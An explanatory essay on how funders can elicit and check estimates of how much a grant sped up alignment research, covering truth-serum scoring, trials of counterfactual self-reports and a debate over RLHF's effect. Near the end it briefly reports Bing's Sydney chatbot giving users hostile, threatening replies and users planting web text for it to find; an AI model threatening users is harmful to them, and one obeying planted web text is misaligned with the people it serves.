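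The split also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the research team is included as an irreplaceable third contributor, it gets 12 months and each funder gets 3 when either funder is enough. When the project needs both funders, all three get 6 months each. Including the researchers can therefore reduce a funder's credit from 9 months to 3, even though the facts haven't changed. It is safer to ask respondents about delay under a stated counterfactual assumption and calculate any division of credit afterwards, because asking for a "fair share in months" combines two questions.

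### Rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

Forecasters usually earn rewards for correct predictions. That can't work here because nobody can observe when a result would otherwise have arrived, but two methods let a funder compare each answer with other respondents' answers.

Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, proposed the first in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Every respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

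Suppose a funder asks 40 employees of an AI company whether the company would have had its own version of a method within a year. Everybody predicts that 70% will say yes and 30% no. In fact 55% say yes and 45% say no. The first part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share (in general, the geometric mean of the predictions):

yes: ln(0.55/0.70) = −0.24

no: ln(0.45/0.30) = +0.41.

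"No" earns more, although it is the less popular answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that people predict carefully. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and here everyone loses the same 0.05.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An employee who believes the company was far from its own version has probably seen signs of it that some colleagues have also seen, so she will expect more people to answer "no" than a colleague who believes the opposite will. Because predictions like that colleague's lower the average, she should expect "no" to be more common than predicted, and her best strategy is to give her real opinion. Prelec proved that this holds for large groups whose members start from the same background beliefs, if the others also answer honestly.

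Experiments suggest that the method can change what people report. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on the score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate.

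In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec applied the method to a more sensitive subject, surveying more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that more truthful answers would earn a larger donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 35% rather than 27% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, since few scientists would falsely confess to these practices, but nobody knows the true rates.

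The main obstacle to using this method for a single alignment grant is that perhaps five people know enough to answer, and the theory behind it requires many more. Five people who know each other could also agree on their answers in advance. The method is better suited to surveying large groups, such as asking a company's whole staff whether they think outside research changed its safety work.

Reciprocal scoring, the second method, needs fewer people. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock described it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, asks each person to predict the other group's median answer, and gives higher rewards for closer predictions. If the other group's median delay is 14 months, someone who said 12 earns more than someone who said 36. A forecaster who expects the other group to weigh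 the evidence carefully can do no better than to weigh it carefully too.

Karger and colleagues first tried this on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters who had to predict another group's answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. In a second study, two groups of skilled forecasters reached similar estimates of how different policies would have affected deaths from Covid-19. That question is closer to counterfactual delay, but the agreement shows only that the groups read the evidence the same way.

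Neither method corrects a mistake that everybody shares. If the whole field believes that a technique was inevitable, a forecaster in a reciprocal tournament does best by repeating that belief, even if they privately doubt it. Neither method corrects the memory failures behind over-claiming either, because a grantee who sincerely overestimates the delay is already being honest.

Reciprocal scoring also penalizes people for using private knowledge. An employee who has seen the company's roadmap may know that the company was three months from its own version of the result. If outsiders would say 14 months, the employee scores better by saying 14 too. The people closest to a grant should therefore supply facts before anyone makes scored estimates. The funder can put these facts in a file and give it to two groups of forecasters who have no connection with the grant. If the employee can't share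 the roadmap, the forecasters will lack the most useful fact, however well the scoring rewards honesty.

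## How accurate such answers are when they can be checked

Reciprocal scoring can show that two groups read the evidence in the same way, but not that either is right. To test whether people can judge what would have happened to them, researchers need a measurement of the alternative. Randomised trials provide one, but only as an average across a group. If a lottery decides who gets a grant, the losers' results show roughly how the winners would have done without one, and researchers can compare those results with how the winners believe they would have done.

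The trials that have made this comparison concern small businesses, job training and programming. None tested estimates of when a research result would otherwise have appeared, so they can't provide an error rate for alignment. They can show which questions people answer badly and in which direction their answers tend to be wrong.

### Winners and losers of a business competition

In late 2011 Nigeria's president launched a national business-plan competition called YouWiN!, which attracted almost 24,000 applications in its first year, according to McKenzie's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2015). The organisers chose 729 of the winners by lottery from 1,841 semi-finalists and gave each about $50,000. McKenzie followed the applicants for three years and found that winning made people more likely to start a firm and to keep it open. It also increased sales and profits,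 and raised the chance that a firm had at least ten workers by more than 20 percentage points.

The money therefore had a large effect, and McKenzie knew its size. Three years after the applications, he asked the winners to imagine that they had lost and the losers to imagine that they had won (*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, 2018). He asked each person for the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and what their monthly sales would be.

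| Who answered | Effect of winning on whether they had a firm | Effect of winning on the firm's size |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | Overestimated | Overestimated |
| Losers | Reasonably accurate | Dramatically overestimated |

The one accurate answer may not reflect much insight. McKenzie notes that the effect on running a firm may have been close to the largest possible. If nearly all the winners had a firm, a loser who assumed they would have one too if they had won would be nearly right without thinking about it.

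In the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, McKenzie explains that winners and losers both overestimated the prize's effect. Winners thought that without the prize they would have done worse than the losers were actually doing, and losers thought that with it they would have done much better than the winners were actually doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winners employ eight people on average and losers five, so the prize adds three. If the winners guess that they would have had three employees without the prize, they imply an effect of five. If the losers guess that they would have had twelve with it, they imply an effect of seven. The average of the two estimates is six, twice the true effect.

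A funder could make the same mistake by asking both its grantees and the teams it rejected, hoping their biases would cancel out. If the grantees say the money saved them a year and the rejected teams say they lost a year without it, both may be exaggerating the effect of funding.

If every grantee doubled the delay, ranking projects by V = b × D would still put them in the right order. But McKenzie also found that the answers could not be used to correctly rank groups of participants by how much they had gained. For a funder choosing between, say, new teams and established ones, this is more serious than uniform exaggeration. McKenzie concluded that such answers can't replace a control group where businesses are changing rapidly, and alignment research probably changes at least as fast.

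### Asking about other people

A trial in Kenya produced a more encouraging result. *A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2017) studied women aged 18 and 19 in three of Nairobi's poorest neighbourhoods. A lottery offered some of them a small franchise business with training, start-up capital and mentoring, offered others just over $200 in unconditional cash, and placed the rest in a control group. Both offers made the women about 10 percentage points more likely to be self-employed. Seven to ten months after the programmes ended, weekly income was 30% higher in the franchise group and 56% higher in the cash group, but both gains had disappeared by the second year.

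Like the Nigerian business owners, the women were poor at estimating how they themselves would have fared otherwise. They were good at estimating the average effect on the whole group, and Brudevold-Newman and colleagues call the women's beliefs about the effect on occupation "remarkably accurate". The estimates were this accurate only after the researchers adjusted for behavioural biases, so a funder who takes answers about averages at face value should expect them to be less accurate.

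Part of the explanation may be that a woman in Nairobi could see how others in her neighbourhood were earning a living, including some who had received no grant, but had to imagine her own life without one. Occupation is also easier to observe than income, which in this case rose and then fell back within two years.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012) proposed asking people who had been through a job programme to imagine 100 similar applicants whose programme was unexpectedly cancelled, and to say how many would have a job today. A funder can ask an alignment grantee about delay in a similar way: *Think of 20 teams with proposals as strong as yours on similar problems. Suppose their funder ran out of money before paying any of them. For how many of the 20 would somebody have published an equivalent result within a year of the team's planned date?*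 An answer of eight means a 40% chance of an equivalent result within a year. If such results arrive at a constant rate, the median delay is about 16 months.

To answer this question, respondents have to remember what happened to comparable teams, so it suits people who have watched many of them. A grantmaker who has followed dozens of applicants can draw on those cases, while a first-time grantee may know of only two or three.

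### What trainees thought of their training

The largest comparison comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main US job training programme for poor people from 1982 to 1998. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used an experiment that had randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving each a two in three chance of a place. About 18 months later, participants answered yes or no to a survey question about whether the programme had helped them get a job or perform better in one.

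The 2012 version of the study sets the answers beside the measured effect on earnings over those 18 months:

| Group | Said that the programme helped | Measured effect on earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | $379 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | $236 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | $463 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | $295 |

The young women were the most positive, although the programme had no detectable effect on their earnings. Two-thirds of the young men said that it had helped them, while the best estimate is that they lost money by it. (Only the adult women's gain is clearly larger than chance could explain, and four groups are too few to establish a pattern.)

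Smith and colleagues therefore tested, within each group, whether people who were predicted to gain more from training were more likely to say that the programme had helped. Nobody can observe one person's gain, so they predicted it from characteristics such as education and past work, using the differences between trainees and controls with the same characteristics. Across eight measures of work and pay, four groups and two sets of characteristics, they made 64 comparisons. At the 10% significance level, three showed a positive relationship and four a negative one, while chance alone would produce about six or seven significant results in total.

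They also tried a method that assumes training doesn't change anyone's earnings rank, so the median earner among the trainees would also have been the median earner without training. With this method, the relationship was strongly positive for adult women, almost absent for adult men, and negative for both groups of young people.

The question may have been too vague to test the trainees' accuracy. A trainee could truthfully say yes because the training led to a more pleasant job at the same pay. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much a person gained. If 20% of one group gain $10 each and 10% of another gain $40 each, more people benefit in the first group, but the average benefit is smaller. Both problems are reasons for a funder not to ask grantees whether a grant "helped".

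But the answers followed a pattern. Trainees were more likely to say the programme had helped if they had a job, earned a lot, or earned more than before. Their answers also varied with the site and type of training, and Smith and colleagues think trainees used the resources put into their training as a sign of how well it had worked. They call the trainees "lay scientists", who try to estimate the effect but use shortcuts a real scientist would reject.

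### The easier questions people answer instead

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found a similar shortcut. When a survey asks how some news changed people's opinion of a politician, many report their opinion of the politician instead. Graham and Coppock recommend asking what the opinion would have been without the news. This is another reason to ask for the calendar date when a result would have arrived without the grant, instead of asking how much the grant "sped things up".

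Even when a question clearly asks what would have happened otherwise, people can answer a different question. *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report* compared how participants in a programme described their state before it began with how they thought they would have been without the programme. The two sets of answers were virtually identical. The participants may have been right, if they would not have changed without the programme, but they more likely just described their earlier state from memory.

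A grantee who is asked where their team would have been a year later without the grant may describe the team as it was when the grant began. This leaves out all the progress the team would have made without the money, so the estimated delay will be too long. For example, a team that had a rough idea when its grant began in January 2025 would, even without the grant, have kept reading, applied elsewhere and perhaps run some small experiments.

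The shortcuts that the trainees used would often lengthen the estimated delay too. A method that half the field now uses may seem to have depended more on its inventors than an obscure one did, and a large grant may seem to have gained more time than a small one. A funder with estimates for 40 projects can check for this by comparing them with each project's grant size and the number of companies that use its result. If these two figures predict the estimates well, and the number of active rivals doesn't predict them at all, respondents are probably measuring success or effort instead of delay.

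### Questions about time

*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) covers two more job programmes. One of them, the National Supported Work experiment, offered jobs to people who had great trouble finding any, such as former prisoners and long-term welfare recipients. Participants' answers about whether the programme had prepared them for a regular job again had essentially no relationship to the predicted gains.

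Participants' answers were more accurate in Connecticut's Jobs First programme, which limited how long people could claim welfare but let them keep more of their benefits while they worked. Its survey asked how far participants agreed with a statement about the time limit: "I went to work sooner than I would have." Smith and colleagues found a modest positive relationship between the answers and the measured effects, especially among older participants. They suspect that the wording helped, since the statement describes a specific event that was partly under the respondent's control.

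Of the job surveys, this one comes closest to asking about counterfactual delay, so it is encouraging. But it is only one programme out of three, and it differed from the others in participants and methods as well as wording. It also measured only agreement with a statement, so even a strong relationship would not show that people can say how many months sooner they went to work.

In July 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial that measured how long programming tasks took. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected the tools to cut task time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

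In the terms used for grants, access to AI is the antecedent and the finished task is the outcome. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who believes that AI saved 20% would say the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. By that answer, not having AI would have delayed the task by 30 minutes, when the task would actually have been finished 19 minutes sooner. The developer is wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

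The developers were judging their own recent work, in a field where they had years of experience. Their tasks were also specific, and Jobs First suggests that a specific event is easier to judge than a vague benefit. But each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. An alignment team also carries out its project only once, so it lacks the same comparison.

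The 19% figure was measured with tools from early 2025 and isn't reliable evidence about later ones. METR began another trial later that year, but in February 2026 *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported problems with it. Some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The early results suggested that the tools had started to save time, though METR thought the missing people and tasks made the estimate unreliable. The new trial changes what we should believe about the tools, but the developers in the first trial still misjudged their own time.

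For alignment grants, the facts that a respondent can compare with something real deserve the most trust. In the model questionnaire, these are mostly in item 1, on the team's other plans. Item 4 is about a world without any philanthropic funding, which nobody has seen. Careful wording can't make up for this. McKenzie asked for numerical answers about a specific alternative and outcome, and the winners still got them wrong.

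### Worlds that can run twice

A simulation can show how one project would have gone otherwise, whereas a trial shows only the average effect on many people. The organiser saves the simulated world at some point, changes one thing, runs it again from there, and compares what happens with what people predicted.

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme called FOCUS to make analysts better at judging how history would have differed if somebody had acted differently on a given date. It found no systematic earlier research on how to improve these judgments. Because nobody can rerun real history, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations instead. IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures with that claim.

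*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests how accurately AI models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight each other. The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of tables and a series of maps, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240.

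To test predictions about a changed world, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game and altered the copy. In one version they switched a civilisation's government to a republic. In another they added 500 gold to its treasury, which is the closest thing in the test to a grant. This was a large sum, since the richest civilisation in their sample report had only 455 gold at turn 60. They ran the altered game and asked each model the same questions with and without information about the change. If the answer given with the information was closer to what happened in the altered game, the information had improved the model's prediction.

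All nine models gained on average from both kinds of change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the gains are on the same scale, they are fairly small.

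A positive gain shows that a model moved its forecast in a useful direction, but the new forecast may still be poor. A further check tested Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine. It scored 0.169 when it knew of no change and 0.165 when the question had an "if" clause that changed nothing, but its score worsened to 0.360 when the clause described the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change and not merely to the word "if". That seems right, but with that clause its answers were also much worse than saying 50% every time.

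Models can also be far too confident about the distant future. When a model gave a treasury value with a stated 10% chance of being too high, the real value was lower about half the time at the longest horizons. The model questionnaire asks for the same kind of figure, an early date with a one in ten chance, so a funder using an AI forecaster should test whether results arrive by such dates only about one time in ten. All nine models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

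The test has shown little about people so far. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two games, spreading their probability over five ranges of values. Their average error was 0.171, and the error of their combined forecast was 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly would have given an error of 0.152. Lee and colleagues present this pilot as a check that people can do the task at all. None of the 24 questions involved an altered game, so the pilot can't show how well people judge what would have happened otherwise.

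Freeciv could also test delay itself, because the game records when each civilisation discovers a technology. In the sample game, the Uyghurs discovered The Republic on turn 58 and the Swiss on turn 60. An organiser could return to an earlier turn, take away the Uyghurs' funds or remove the Uyghurs from the game, and see when any civilisation first discovers The Republic. The game involves chance, so one rerun isn't enough. Running the game 100 times with the change and 100 times without it would give two distributions of dates, and the difference between their averages would be the true average delay. Grantmakers could then give their three dates for many such cases in an afternoon and learn how often they were right.

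Good results in the game would not prove that somebody can judge alignment grants. As Lee and colleagues point out, the game's rules are fixed and its opponents are simple programs. These opponents don't read each other's papers, change jobs, or wait for a different funder to pay first. Poor results would be more informative, because somebody whose 80% ranges contain the answer only 40% of the time in a game with a full written record probably needs wider ranges for alignment too.

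### Correcting answers with known errors

If people are wrong in a consistent way, a funder can measure the error and correct for it. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) do this for choices in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*. People's answers about what they would buy are biased, and usually overstate what they would pay, but they still tend to rise and fall with actual purchases.

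In their laboratory test, some participants made real decisions about buying snacks at 25 and 75 cents. Others only said what they would do, and answered related questions about each snack. The researchers then pretended to know the real sales of each snack at only one of the two prices. They worked out how the hypothetical answers at that price related to real sales, and used this relationship to predict sales at the other price. If H₀ and H₁ are the average hypothetical answers without and with some change, and β is the number that converts answers into real choices, the estimated effect of the change is

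(H₁ − H₀) × β.

The corrected estimates came close to the true effect of the price. The method also worked on a lending website. Online workers judged how appealing loan requests would be with and without a promise of matching funds, and an experiment on the site measured the true effect.

Trying to get unbiased answers in the first place was less successful. In the snack test, Bernheim and colleagues asked some people to take the question seriously and others to say what they thought other people would choose. These changes mostly added new biases without removing the old one, so the Nairobi result doesn't justify trusting every question about other people.

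The correction requires that answers relate to reality in the same way in both situations, and that the cases cover a wide enough range. The researchers' estimate was very close to the truth when they used only sales at the higher price. It was further off when they used only sales at the lower price, because the answers at that price didn't cover the range of answers at the higher one.

### Which alignment cases could serve

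To correct estimates of delay, a funder needs projects with both a stated delay and a measured one. Refused applicants are the obvious source, since the funder can follow up with them. Before deciding, the funder would ask every applicant how many months later they would finish if refused. It would later record the actual delay for those it refused.

Suppose that four refused teams predicted delays of 6, 12, 18 and 24 months, and that the real delays were 4, 5, 11 and 12. The straight line that fits these best is

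measured delay = 0.5 + 0.5 × stated delay.

If a funded team had predicted a delay of 12 months before the decision, the corrected estimate is 6.5. If the stated delays had turned out to be unrelated to the real ones, as in the JTPA study, the line would be flat and every funded team would get the average of eight months. The calculation therefore also shows how far to trust the answers: the flatter the line, the more the estimate should rely on the reference class. (Four teams are far too few for this in practice. A funder would want dozens, and would have to allow for those that never finish.)

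The funder should correct only answers that the teams gave before the decision. A funded team that answers after its method has succeeded is in a different position from a team still waiting to hear, and McKenzie's winners and losers didn't make errors of the same size. Applicants may also exaggerate when asking for money, but the line corrects for this if funded and refused teams exaggerate equally.

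Choosing starting dates by lottery would give cleaner evidence. A funder with more good proposals than it can pay for at once could draw lots to decide which teams start now and which start in six months. Before the draw, each team would predict how much later it would publish if it had to wait. The difference between the two groups' average publication dates would show whether the predictions were right on average. A six-month wait might delay publication by only three months if teams used the time to plan, or by a year if key people took other jobs. This could go wrong, as METR's second trial shows, if the teams that expected to lose the most from waiting refused to enter the draw.

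The best cases for checking lab staff's predictions are methods that the company has started to develop and nobody outside has published. An employee would predict when each method will be ready if no outside group publishes it first. If none does, the company's completion date shows whether the employee was right. Outsiders will tend to publish the easier methods first, so the remaining cases will be harder than average and take longer. The funder can reduce this problem by comparing predictions with completion dates only among methods that looked equally hard at the start. The same records could later help the funder decide how much weight to give each employee's estimates.

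Each of these cases concerns one grant, one team or one company, and a delay of perhaps a few months to two years. They can't be used to correct an answer that losing all philanthropic funding would have delayed a result by four years, because none of them involves a change that large.

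## Why informed people disagree about the same project

Two people can know the same facts, answer honestly and still give very different estimates of the delay. A good public example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique OpenAI used in building ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly.

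Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and for part of that time led the team that applied it to language models. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, he argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) that the early work had done more good than harm. The main objection to that work was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, pressed this objection in the comments.

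They ended by estimating how much later artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks and said that he hadn't thought about it much. Habryka guessed 8 to 16. The midpoints, 2.5 and 12 weeks, differ by a factor of about five. (Both men were treating an earlier AGI mainly as a cost, so here a longer delay counts against the work.)

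Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's answers comes from disagreements that they stated, and evidence could help resolve some of them. Each also had a reason to prefer his own answer. Christiano had helped to build the technique, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

### Which delay they were estimating

The post was about RLHF, but the two final estimates were about ChatGPT. Along the way, the discussion used several antecedents and outcomes:

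| Imagined away | Outcome | Estimated effect | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days later | Christiano |
| ChatGPT | Investment in AI | $10 billion less | Habryka |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks later | Christiano |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks later | Habryka |

The "few days" figure comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after writing the post. He estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. That is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

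Delaying a research result usually delays its more distant effects by less. Suppose that without RLHF, a chatbot good enough to sell and the rush of investment that followed would both have come six months later. AGI might then arrive only two weeks later, because investors who start late can spend more to catch up, and because AGI also depends on chips and ideas that ChatGPT did little to speed up. Two people who agree on all of this could still answer "six months" and "two weeks" if one is thinking of the chatbot and the other of AGI.

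Estimating RLHF's effect also requires deciding how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka put this at half or more, which makes RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. If "much the same" means that RLHF accounts for a tenth of the effect, his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT becomes one to three days for RLHF. Using the midpoints again, their estimates for RLHF, the research that the post was defending, then differ by a factor of 24, although their estimates for ChatGPT were fairly close.

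### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka first claimed that ChatGPT should count as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano called this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much Habryka thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka answered $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably agree with that estimate.

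Christiano had also objected to the unit. He would rather have asked how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. In his view, ChatGPT took off because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That happened in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought $10 billion forward by that long, the gain was the same as having an extra $2.9 billion in place for one year. (GPT-4 might have attracted less attention if ChatGPT hadn't come first, so the real interval could be longer.)

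Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He said this depends on how fast investment was already growing and how quickly extra money stops helping. His broader estimate, for the release as a whole, was one to four weeks.

Habryka started from the same $10 billion and reached a longer delay for three reasons. He thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which accounts for most of the gap. He also expected the first investments to lead to more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

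Expressing the disagreement in weeks made it much more useful. Two ranges in weeks can be compared, unlike "$10 billion" and "totally unreasonable", and Habryka remarked that his range wasn't "enormously far away" from Christiano's. The conversion also gave funders specific questions to ask next, such as where the new money went in 2023 and how much of it paid for training larger models rather than adding chatbots to existing products.

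The conversion depends on the total used. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. $10 billion is 20% of that total, which comes to between eight and ten weeks at Christiano's rate of roughly half a week per percentage point. That is within Habryka's range. But a narrower definition of the total has to apply to ChatGPT's contribution as well, which would also make the $10 billion smaller.

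### When the effects seem to exceed the total

Christiano had a more general objection to large claims about single causes. He listed other things that had affected investment in AI, such as the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the training of particular models. He argued that if each gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects will add up to far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

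Habryka tried to show that his claim fitted within the limit. He guessed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That half came to between $50 billion and $125 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it. He thought this share was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then pointed out, against his own side, that effects don't have to add up to the total variation. If causes are independent, it is their variances that add up. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) In his example, investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and 100 separate causes each move it up or down by $10 billion:

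100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)².

The 100 effects can add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, because in most years some raise investment while others lower it.

Habryka accepted the correction, which makes his claim easier to defend. If 50% is the standard deviation, the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion to $250 billion. Products account for half the variance, so their standard deviation is $71 billion to $177 billion. A $10 billion effect then corresponds to only 0.3% to 2% of the product-related variance, instead of 8% to 20%.

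That shows only that the claim is possible, not that it is right. The arithmetic also assumes independent causes, but Google decided to spend more partly in response to ChatGPT, so the two can't be counted separately. Another commenter gave the extreme case of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company alone. Each can truthfully claim all of the company's impact, as two funders can when a project needs both.

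### Whether something simpler would have worked

The most technical disagreement was about the next-best method, supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers that people write or pick from the model's own output. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained this way on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He credited ChatGPT's success mainly to an interface anybody could use and a public that had not kept up with progress since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to collect, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, especially over controversial answers, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

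Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a test of RLHF's effect. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest. It used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had used the models on most days for a year noticed little difference between the two. Another had found the older model unimpressive in several small Turing tests, and felt on ChatGPT's first day that ChatGPT was much better at dialogue.

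The test is weaker than it looks because, as commenters noted, OpenAI could have changed other things between the two models, perhaps including the text they first learned from. The older model, text-davinci-002, had also learned from human ratings, although by a simpler method. Some people use "RLHF" for any training that rewards a model according to people's judgements, so for them removing RLHF would also remove text-davinci-002. People who define RLHF more narrowly would keep that model as a substitute and will give a shorter delay. Before asking how much later chatbots would have come without RLHF, an interviewer needs to say which of these methods would still exist.

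The two sides were also judging different qualities. One commenter suspected that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. A researcher who picks the best of five answers will hardly notice the difference, but a company may have to withdraw a chatbot that insults a customer.

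### Bing's early chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its search engine, Bing, and it gave some users hostile and threatening replies. Habryka saw this as new evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on chat transcripts without OpenAI's RLHF. If so, Sydney was an example of the next-best method in use, and Habryka judged the result "economically unviable".

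A real product built without the disputed technique is the kind of evidence that counterfactual questions usually lack, and in principle it is worth more than either man's intuition. But this example has several weaknesses:

- How Microsoft had trained the chatbot was a guess.
- Sydney could search the web, and users deliberately planted text for it to find. The davinci models had never faced that kind of attack, so RLHF was not the only difference.
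- The training may simply have been poor. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had used RLHF.

Habryka doubted the last explanation and offered to bet. If Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, he expected its failures to remain much worse than ChatGPT's. A bet like this is a good way to handle this kind of disagreement because it replaces a question about what would have happened, which nobody can observe, with one about the following months. Both sides would first need to agree how to find out which method Microsoft had used, since companies often don't publish this.

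Even a clear result would be better evidence about quality than about delay. Suppose that supervised training was inadequate in February 2023 but would have been good enough by August, after six months of collecting better examples. RLHF would then have brought a usable chatbot forward by six months at most. Habryka's conclusion depends on how long supervised training would have remained inadequate, but his evidence concerns how poorly it worked at the time.

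### Whether another lab would have built it

Even if supervised training wasn't good enough, somebody else might still have developed RLHF, and Christiano said he had never doubted this. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

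Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka asked for evidence from organisations independent of Christiano's work. He said that the only capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. A system at Google DeepMind might not be independent either, because Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, later left for DeepMind.

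Christiano's history of the project gives some support for a longer delay. He writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and people rarely race to build something they think won't work. He also planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, and says this was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. If a rival had started later and made the same mistake, its version would have arrived later than predicted.

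The two parts of the dispute are connected, however. If supervised training was nearly as good, companies would have lost little without RLHF. If it was much worse, they would have had a strong reason to look for something better, and might have found RLHF quickly. Christiano made a version of this argument when he said that the most likely world without RLHF is one where cruder methods work just as well. For the delay to be long, the substitute must be poor and companies must fail to see what they are missing. Habryka thinks this is roughly what happened before ChatGPT. He recalls, though he says he may be misremembering, that Christiano used to argue that RLHF couldn't matter much commercially because companies would otherwise be working on it already.

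Habryka also complained that people who worked on RLHF used to say the work probably wouldn't happen without them, and now said it would have happened anyway. Claiming a counterfactual benefit and an inevitable harm from the same work deserves suspicion, but Christiano had a coherent reply. He said his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and others would have done so once it did. The formula for adoption delay shows how both claims could be true. Suppose the team had RLHF working on language models in 2019, and companies couldn't profit from it before 2022. If a rival would have had it by 2021, the research came two years early, but the products came no earlier. If the rival would have needed until 2023, the research came four years early and the products one year early.

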